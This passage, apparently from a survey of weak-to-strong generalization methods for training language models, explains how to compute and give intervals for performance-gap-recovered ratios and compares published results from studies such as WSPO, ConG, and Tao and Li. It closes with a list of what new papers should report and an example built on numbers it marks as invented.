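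Averaging hides this choice without reducing the error. All five ratios use the same student and the same ceiling, so if the ceiling's score is too low, all five are too high. The average also gives extra influence to the weak models closest to the ceiling, because their gaps are the smallest. If Pythia had scored 0.740 instead of 0.680, its PGR would have been −2.0, and the average would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.17. Calculating a single PGR from the average of the five floor scores would have given 0.66.

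Franz likewise finds that averaging individual ratios can be biased and much noisier than dividing one average by another. In the actual data the two methods differ by less than 0.01, but only because the five gaps happen to be similar. A study should average the floor scores before dividing and also report PGR from the best supervisor.

### Bootstrapping prompts and seeds together

A bootstrap estimates random error by repeatedly resampling the existing data. Some items appear more than once in a sample and others not at all, and the spread of the results approximates the spread that new data would give. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that resamples training seeds and test examples together.

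They demonstrated it on BERT, an early language model, by comparing two ways of reducing gender bias with 25 training runs each. Their p-value was the share of resamples in which the apparent improvement disappeared or reversed. It was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 with only the examples, and 0.132 with both. A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear effect that resampling both didn't support.

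For PGR, the procedure is:

1. Train the student and the ceiling with several seeds each, and the floor too if it is a trained model. Score every model on the same prompts with the same judge.
2. Draw a new set of prompts with replacement, keeping all responses and judgments for a prompt together. Use this set for all three models.
3. Draw training runs with replacement. If a student and a floor come from the same weak-model run, draw them as a pair, and otherwise draw each model's runs independently.
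4. Recompute all three scores, including any conversion to log-odds, and then the gap and PGR.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range includes zero, report the three raw scores and their differences instead of PGR.
6. Otherwise, report the middle 95% of the PGR values as the interval for the ratio.

Franz's simulations suggest a stricter limit for the last step, with the ordinary bootstrap reliable if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. For two models scoring near 50% with a correlation of 0.5, this requires a gap of at least 15 points on 100 prompts, 6.7 on 500 and 5.3 on 805, before allowing for variation between training seeds.

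Three seeds are barely enough to resample. About one bootstrap resample in nine picks the same run three times, and the bootstrap understates the standard error from seeds by about 18%. Printing each run's scores, as Cui and colleagues did for conservative DPO, lets readers see how little data the interval is based on. With a single run, as in the CW-PO experiments, the bootstrap can't measure the error from seeds.

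### Fieller's interval

When the gap is uncertain, Fieller's method is safer because it never divides by it. For each possible recovered fraction r, it compares the student's score with a mixture of the other two:

student − (r × ceiling + (1 − r) × floor)

If r is the true fraction, this difference should be zero apart from random error. The 95% interval consists of every r for which the difference is no more than 1.96 times its standard error away from zero.

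In the Llama version of the WSPO experiment, for example, the gap on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was 5.7 points with the starting model as the floor, and PGR was 1.49. Fieller's interval is 0.92 to 3.17, assuming the usual win-rate error for 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between models. Treating the gap as exact would give 0.89 to 2.09 and leave out most of the uncertainty on the high side. Neither interval includes variation between training runs.

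If the gap isn't clearly different from zero, Fieller's method doesn't give a finite interval. In the main WSPO experiment on Arena-Hard, the ceiling was 0.4 points below the starting model and the student 9.9 points above it. Under the same assumptions for 500 prompts, the method excludes only the values between about −1.5 and 2.9. The student clearly improved, but the ceiling could be slightly above or below the starting model, so PGR could be a large positive number or a large negative one. With a noisier student, the method might exclude no values at all. Franz cites a proof that any method which always gives a finite interval can fall far short of its stated confidence, so switching to such a method wouldn't solve the problem.

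When researchers leave out PGR because the gap is too uncertain, the ratios they do report are a selected group, and their 95% intervals can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore set the rule for leaving out PGR before seeing the results, and publish the raw scores for every experiment, including those without a reported PGR.

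## Which published numbers can be compared

Of the five main studies that use weak models to train strong ones to generate text, only one reports PGR. Readers can calculate it from the published scores of three others, but not for the fifth, ConG, because ConG did not train a ceiling model.

### The studies side by side

The first table lists what each study trained, with Zhu and colleagues' experiments on base and chat models in separate rows.

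| Study | Weak model → strong model | Training data | Possible floors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Five models of about 1B → Llama-2-7B | 2,000 home-assistant requests with weak labels | The weak models | Same strong model, correct answers |
| Tao and Li | OPT-125M → OPT (1.3B to 13B) and three 7B models | HH-RLHF or TL;DR | Starting model | Same pairs, human labels |
| Zhu and colleagues, base models | Qwen2-1.5B → Qwen2-7B | UltraChat for SFT, then UltraFeedback | Weak model after DPO, strong model after SFT | Strong model after DPO |
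| Zhu and colleagues, chat models | Qwen2-1.5B → Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Weak model after DPO, starting model | Strong model after DPO |
| Afzali and colleagues | OPT-125M → OPT (1.3B to 13B), Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5 (1.5B to 14B) | HH-RLHF, TL;DR or UltraFeedback | Strong model after SFT | Same pairs, the dataset's own labels |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Qwen2.5-3B → Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B → Llama-3-8B, all chat models | Weak model's answers to UltraFeedback prompts | Weak model after DPO, starting model | None |

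The second table covers the scoring. Apart from the slot-filling result, its PGR values come from calculations on the published scores.

| Study | Score | Opponent | Judge | Training runs | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | F1 on extracted details | None | Answer key | 3 | Reported, up to 0.705 |
| Tao and Li | Mean gold reward | None | Reward model | 1, plus 5 other data splits for one student | 1.08 for OPT-1.3B |
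| Zhu and colleagues, base models | Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | GPT-4-0314, GPT-4 Turbo, none | GPT-4o mini | No repeats reported | 1.18 to 5.98, from the weak floor |
| Zhu and colleagues, chat models | Same | Same | Same | No repeats reported | About 1.5 for Llama on two benchmarks, unusable for Qwen2 |
| Afzali and colleagues | Win rate | Student's own SFT version | Reward model, GPT-4 | 1 | Only if the floor is 50% |
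| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4-0314, GPT-4-1106-preview | GPT-4-1106-preview | No repeats reported | Not computable |

No two of these studies use the same combination of starting model, score and judge. The tables leave out methods tested only on mathematics or code, such as those of Feng and colleagues and Park and colleagues, because a checker's pass rate can't be compared with a judge's rating of prose.

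The published error bars also measure different things. Cui and colleagues report standard deviations across repeated training runs. Afzali and colleagues split the test prompts into three parts, scored the same trained model on each, and reported the standard deviation of those scores. The Arena-Hard errors for ConG are between 2 and 3 points, which is about what 500 prompts would produce without any variation in training.

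### ConG's results

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* compares ConG with earlier methods on the same two strong models. ConG trains the strong model on text that a weak model generates by contrastive decoding. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates for Arena-Hard.

| | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
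|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 13.8 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Weak model after DPO | 29.4 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 29.3 |
| Weak model after ConG on its own text | 35.9 | 53.5 | 34.7 | 32.6 |
| Strong starting model | 32.3 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| SFT on the weak model's text from before DPO | 17.8 | 31.3 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| SFT on the weak model's text from after DPO | 33.0 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 25.9 |
| Tao and Li's method | 36.8 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
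| WSPO, modified | 18.6 | 33.7 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| ConG, SFT stage only | 38.7 | 57.8 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| ConG, both stages | 43.0 | 61.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

ConG gave the best student in every column. The gains seem to come from the contrastive decoding, because SFT on text the weak model generated normally after DPO barely changed the strong model, while SFT on contrastive text raised the Qwen2.5 student by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.7 on Arena-Hard. Some of the improvement probably comes from longer responses, since the Qwen2.5 student gained 21.7 points in raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate but only 10.7 with length controlled.

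The results also held when the weak and strong models came from different families. The Qwen2.5 student averaged 51.7 over the four published scores with a Llama supervisor, compared with 52.7 with a Qwen2.5 supervisor. The Llama student averaged 42.8 with a Qwen2.5 supervisor, compared with 41.6 with a Llama supervisor.

After DPO, the 3B Llama model beat the 8B starting model on both benchmarks, and the 3B Qwen2.5 model beat the 7B starting model on Arena-Hard. In the WSPO experiments, by contrast, the starting model was far ahead of its supervisor. Here, the weak model after DPO is usually a higher floor than the strong starting model, and the weak model after ConG on its own text is higher still. The strong students beat that highest floor by 3.6 to 10.7 points.

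The developers had the weak model write five answers to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They then used DPO to train the weak model to prefer the best answer to the worst. If the ceiling were a strong model trained the same way, PGR would measure how much of ArmoRM's training signal reaches the student through the 3B weak model.

A guessed ceiling doesn't give a usable PGR. If DPO had raised the strong Qwen2.5 model by as many points as it raised the weak one, ConG's PGR, measured from the starting model, would be 0.69 on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.01 on Arena-Hard.

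### Why WSPO failed in the re-run

The strangest row in the ConG table is WSPO, which greatly improved Zhu and colleagues' chat model but made both strong models much worse in the re-run. The two Qwen experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Weak model | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
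| Weak model's DPO data | UltraFeedback pairs, rated by GPT-4 | Its own answers, rated by ArmoRM |
| Weak model's Arena-Hard score, before → after DPO | 2.4 → 4.0 | 33.8 → 44.3 |
| Text for the WSPO stage | UltraFeedback responses | Samples from the weak model |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4-1106-preview |
| Student's AlpacaEval 2 score, before → after WSPO | 30.73 → 47.04 | 32.3 → 18.6 |
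| Student's Arena-Hard score, before → after WSPO | 39.7 → 49.6 | 40.1 → 33.7 |

**The judge** is unlikely to explain the discrepancy between the original and re-run WSPO results. ConG's developers repeated the evaluation with GPT-5 as the judge and with human raters on 10% of it, and WSPO's AlpacaEval 2 score stayed more than 12 points below the starting model's both times. The re-run student also got worse on tests that need no judge. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it fell from 80.4% to 77.1%, while the original WSPO student stayed at about 77.9%.

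**The model version** doesn't explain the drop by itself either. WSPO failed with both Llama and Qwen2.5, and with both cross-family pairs. Zhu and colleagues had raised the Arena-Hard score of one of the same strong models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 38.9 to 53.8, but in that test they copied the change SimPO had made to that same model rather than to a smaller one.

**Too little training** could explain a smaller gain but probably not a large loss, because a student that had barely trained should score about the same as its starting model. Zhu and colleagues also got a high win rate in their dialogue experiment after only 1,000 steps, about half a pass through UltraFeedback at their batch size.

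**The training text** is a better candidate. The ConG paper replaces the outside responses with the weak model's own samples, to keep outside supervision out of the comparison, and acknowledges in an appendix that this lowers WSPO's performance. Low-quality text alone shouldn't prevent a gain, since Zhu and colleagues still got one when they trained on UltraFeedback's rejected responses. But the log-ratio that WSPO copies can't have a negative average over samples from the weak model after DPO, because that average is a KL divergence, and it can't have a positive average over samples from before DPO. So training on the weak model's samples pushes the student mostly towards that text or mostly away from it, whereas a mix of outside responses could push it both ways.

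The amplification may have made this worse. The re-run apparently kept the original γ of 0.1, which turns a threefold increase in a response's likelihood during DPO into a roughly 59,000-fold increase in the student's target. The original weak model hardly improved during DPO, but the new one gained 10.5 points on Arena-Hard and may have changed much more. When Zhu and colleagues used a weak model trained with SimPO, they set γ to 0.5, and the 8B Llama student gained only 2.3 points. The best setting may well depend on how the weak model was trained. ConG's developers tuned their own method's learning rate and decoding, but they describe only one configuration for WSPO.

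Neither paper separates the last two explanations, but someone could do so fairly easily by repeating the re-run with UltraFeedback responses, and then with γ at 0.5 and 1. Until then, the ConG table is good evidence against this version of WSPO but weak evidence against the published method, a difference that is easy to miss when reading only the main table.

### Three grades of comparison

Scores can be compared safely if they come from the same table and share a judge, floor and ceiling. Scores from two papers can be compared with care if the papers use the same starting model and benchmark version but differ in something else, such as the judge. It is not meaningful to compare PGR values computed from different kinds of scores, or win rates measured against each model's own baseline.

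| Comparison | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ConG and Tao and Li's method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Safe | Same table, judge and starting model |
| Weak and human labels for OPT-1.3B in Tao and Li | Safe | Only the source of the labels differs |
| Gains of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard in the ConG and WSPO papers | With care | Different judges |
| Weak and human labels on TL;DR in Tao and Li and Afzali and colleagues | With care | Same models and reward model, different scores and training |
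| ConG's 43.0 and WSPO's 47.04 on AlpacaEval 2 | Not meaningful | Different starting models and judges |
| PGR of 0.705 for slot filling and 1.08 for OPT-1.3B | Not meaningful | Different scores, floors and tasks |
| Win rates of small and large students in Afzali and colleagues | Not meaningful | Each student has its own baseline |

**Safe comparisons** can be useful even without a ceiling. Two students with the same floor and ceiling have PGRs in proportion to their gains, because the ceiling cancels:

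PGR of A / PGR of B = (A − floor) / (B − floor)

With the starting model as the floor, ConG's Qwen2.5 student gained 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and the student trained by Tao and Li's method gained 4.5. ConG therefore recovered about 2.4 times as much of the gap, for any ceiling above the floor. On Arena-Hard the ratio is 1.8. A developer can tell from these ratios which method did better, but not whether either got close to what good supervision would achieve.

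A ceiling borrowed from another paper can distort PGR when the two papers used different judges. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 38.9 to 52.2 with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. ConG used the same starting model, benchmark and opponent, but with its judge the starting model scored only 25.2 before training. Using 52.2 as the ceiling gives ConG's student a PGR of 18.1/27.0, or 0.67. Dividing the student's 18.1-point gain by SimPO's 13.3-point gain instead gives 1.36, and doing the same in log-odds gives 1.52.

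The 0.67 is wrong because the denominator includes the difference between the judges. The other two are reasonable rough estimates, provided that the judges would measure similar gains. They suggest that ConG's student improved at least as much as one trained with SimPO, but I wouldn't rely much on the decimals.

ConG's own developers could settle the matter by having their judge score the SimPO model.

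Published numbers are harder to compare when **the same experiment gives opposite results**. Afzali and colleagues re-ran Tao and Li's method on TL;DR with the same labeller, the same four OPT students and the same reward model. Tao and Li had found that weak labels beat human labels at every student size, but in the re-run weak labels did worse at every size. Their win rates were 44.7% against 53.7% for human labels with OPT-1.3B, and 53.5% against 57.0% with OPT-13B.

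Tao and Li made one pass through the data in the DPO stage, while Afzali and colleagues made five, and the labellers learned from different shares of the human labels. Tao and Li also averaged the rewards, while Afzali and colleagues counted wins over an SFT version. As on HH-RLHF, different SFT baselines could explain the result, but for OPT-1.3B the weak-label baseline would have to beat the human-label one on about 59% of prompts. Nobody has published that comparison, so the conflict is unresolved.

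**Win rates over a model's own baseline** are especially misleading across model sizes. Afzali and colleagues warn that "larger models may not score higher GRA", their name for the reward model's win rate, because a better baseline is harder to improve on. PGR doesn't fix this. The table shows their Qwen2.5 students on HH-RLHF, with PGR calculated from a floor of 50%:

| Student | Human labels | Confidence-weighted weak labels | PGR |
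|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.4 | 63.3 | 3.91 |
| 3B | 66.0 | 73.3 | 1.46 |
| 7B | 71.1 | 75.2 | 1.19 |
| 14B | 78.8 | 80.6 | 1.06 |

These results don't show whether weak supervision works better or worse on larger students. Win rates rise with student size, but the baseline changes from row to row. PGR falls mainly because human labels improved the smallest student so little.

Numbers may not be comparable even when they come from the same paper. Another table by Afzali and colleagues gives the 7B student trained with human labels a win rate of 61.8% instead of 71.1%, possibly because the table comes from an earlier experiment with different settings. Using 61.8% as the ceiling would raise PGR from 1.19 to 2.14.

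### What a new paper should report

A paper doesn't have to report PGR itself, but it should give readers enough to calculate it:

- The exact version of every model, and the data, labels and training method behind each one.
- Raw scores for the weak supervisor, the starting model, the student and the ceiling, all on the same prompts. If the supervisor can't write, the paper should say so.
- The benchmark version, number of prompts, opponent, judge version and judge's instructions, including how the researchers handled answer order and ties.
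- The score of every training run, and whether the error bars cover prompts, training runs or both.
- The settings that the researchers tried for each method, including the ceiling, and how they chose among them.
- Any change to a published method, stated next to its score in the main table.
- The models' responses and the judge's verdict on each prompt.

The responses matter most in the long run because companies withdraw old judge models, and without the responses nobody can rescore the floor and ceiling with a new judge.

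The following example uses invented numbers throughout:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 1B chat model, trained on 20,000 human-labelled pairs, win rate 31.0% |
| Starting model | 8B model after SFT, win rate 40.0% |
| Student | Starting model after DPO on 40,000 other pairs with weak labels, win rates 51.1%, 52.0% and 52.9% in three runs, mean 52.0% |
| Ceiling | Starting model after DPO on the same 40,000 pairs with human labels, win rates 54.8%, 56.3% and 56.9% in three runs, mean 56.0% |
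| Tuning | Same four values of β for student and ceiling, chosen on 200 separate prompts |
| Test | 800 prompts, both answer orders, ties count as half a win |
| Opponent | One fixed 8B chat model for all four models |
| Judge | One dated model version from an unrelated family |
| Gap between starting model and ceiling | 16.0 points, 95% interval 12.3 to 19.7 |
| PGR from the starting model | 12.0/16.0 = 0.75, 95% interval 0.55 to 0.99 |
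| PGR in log-odds | 0.75 |
| PGR from the weak supervisor | 21.0/25.0 = 0.84 |

The intervals in this example account for variation across both prompts and training runs, and assume a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results on the same prompts. A later study that starts from the same 8B model could reuse the published responses for its floor and ceiling, and would only need to train its own student and have one judge score all the responses together.
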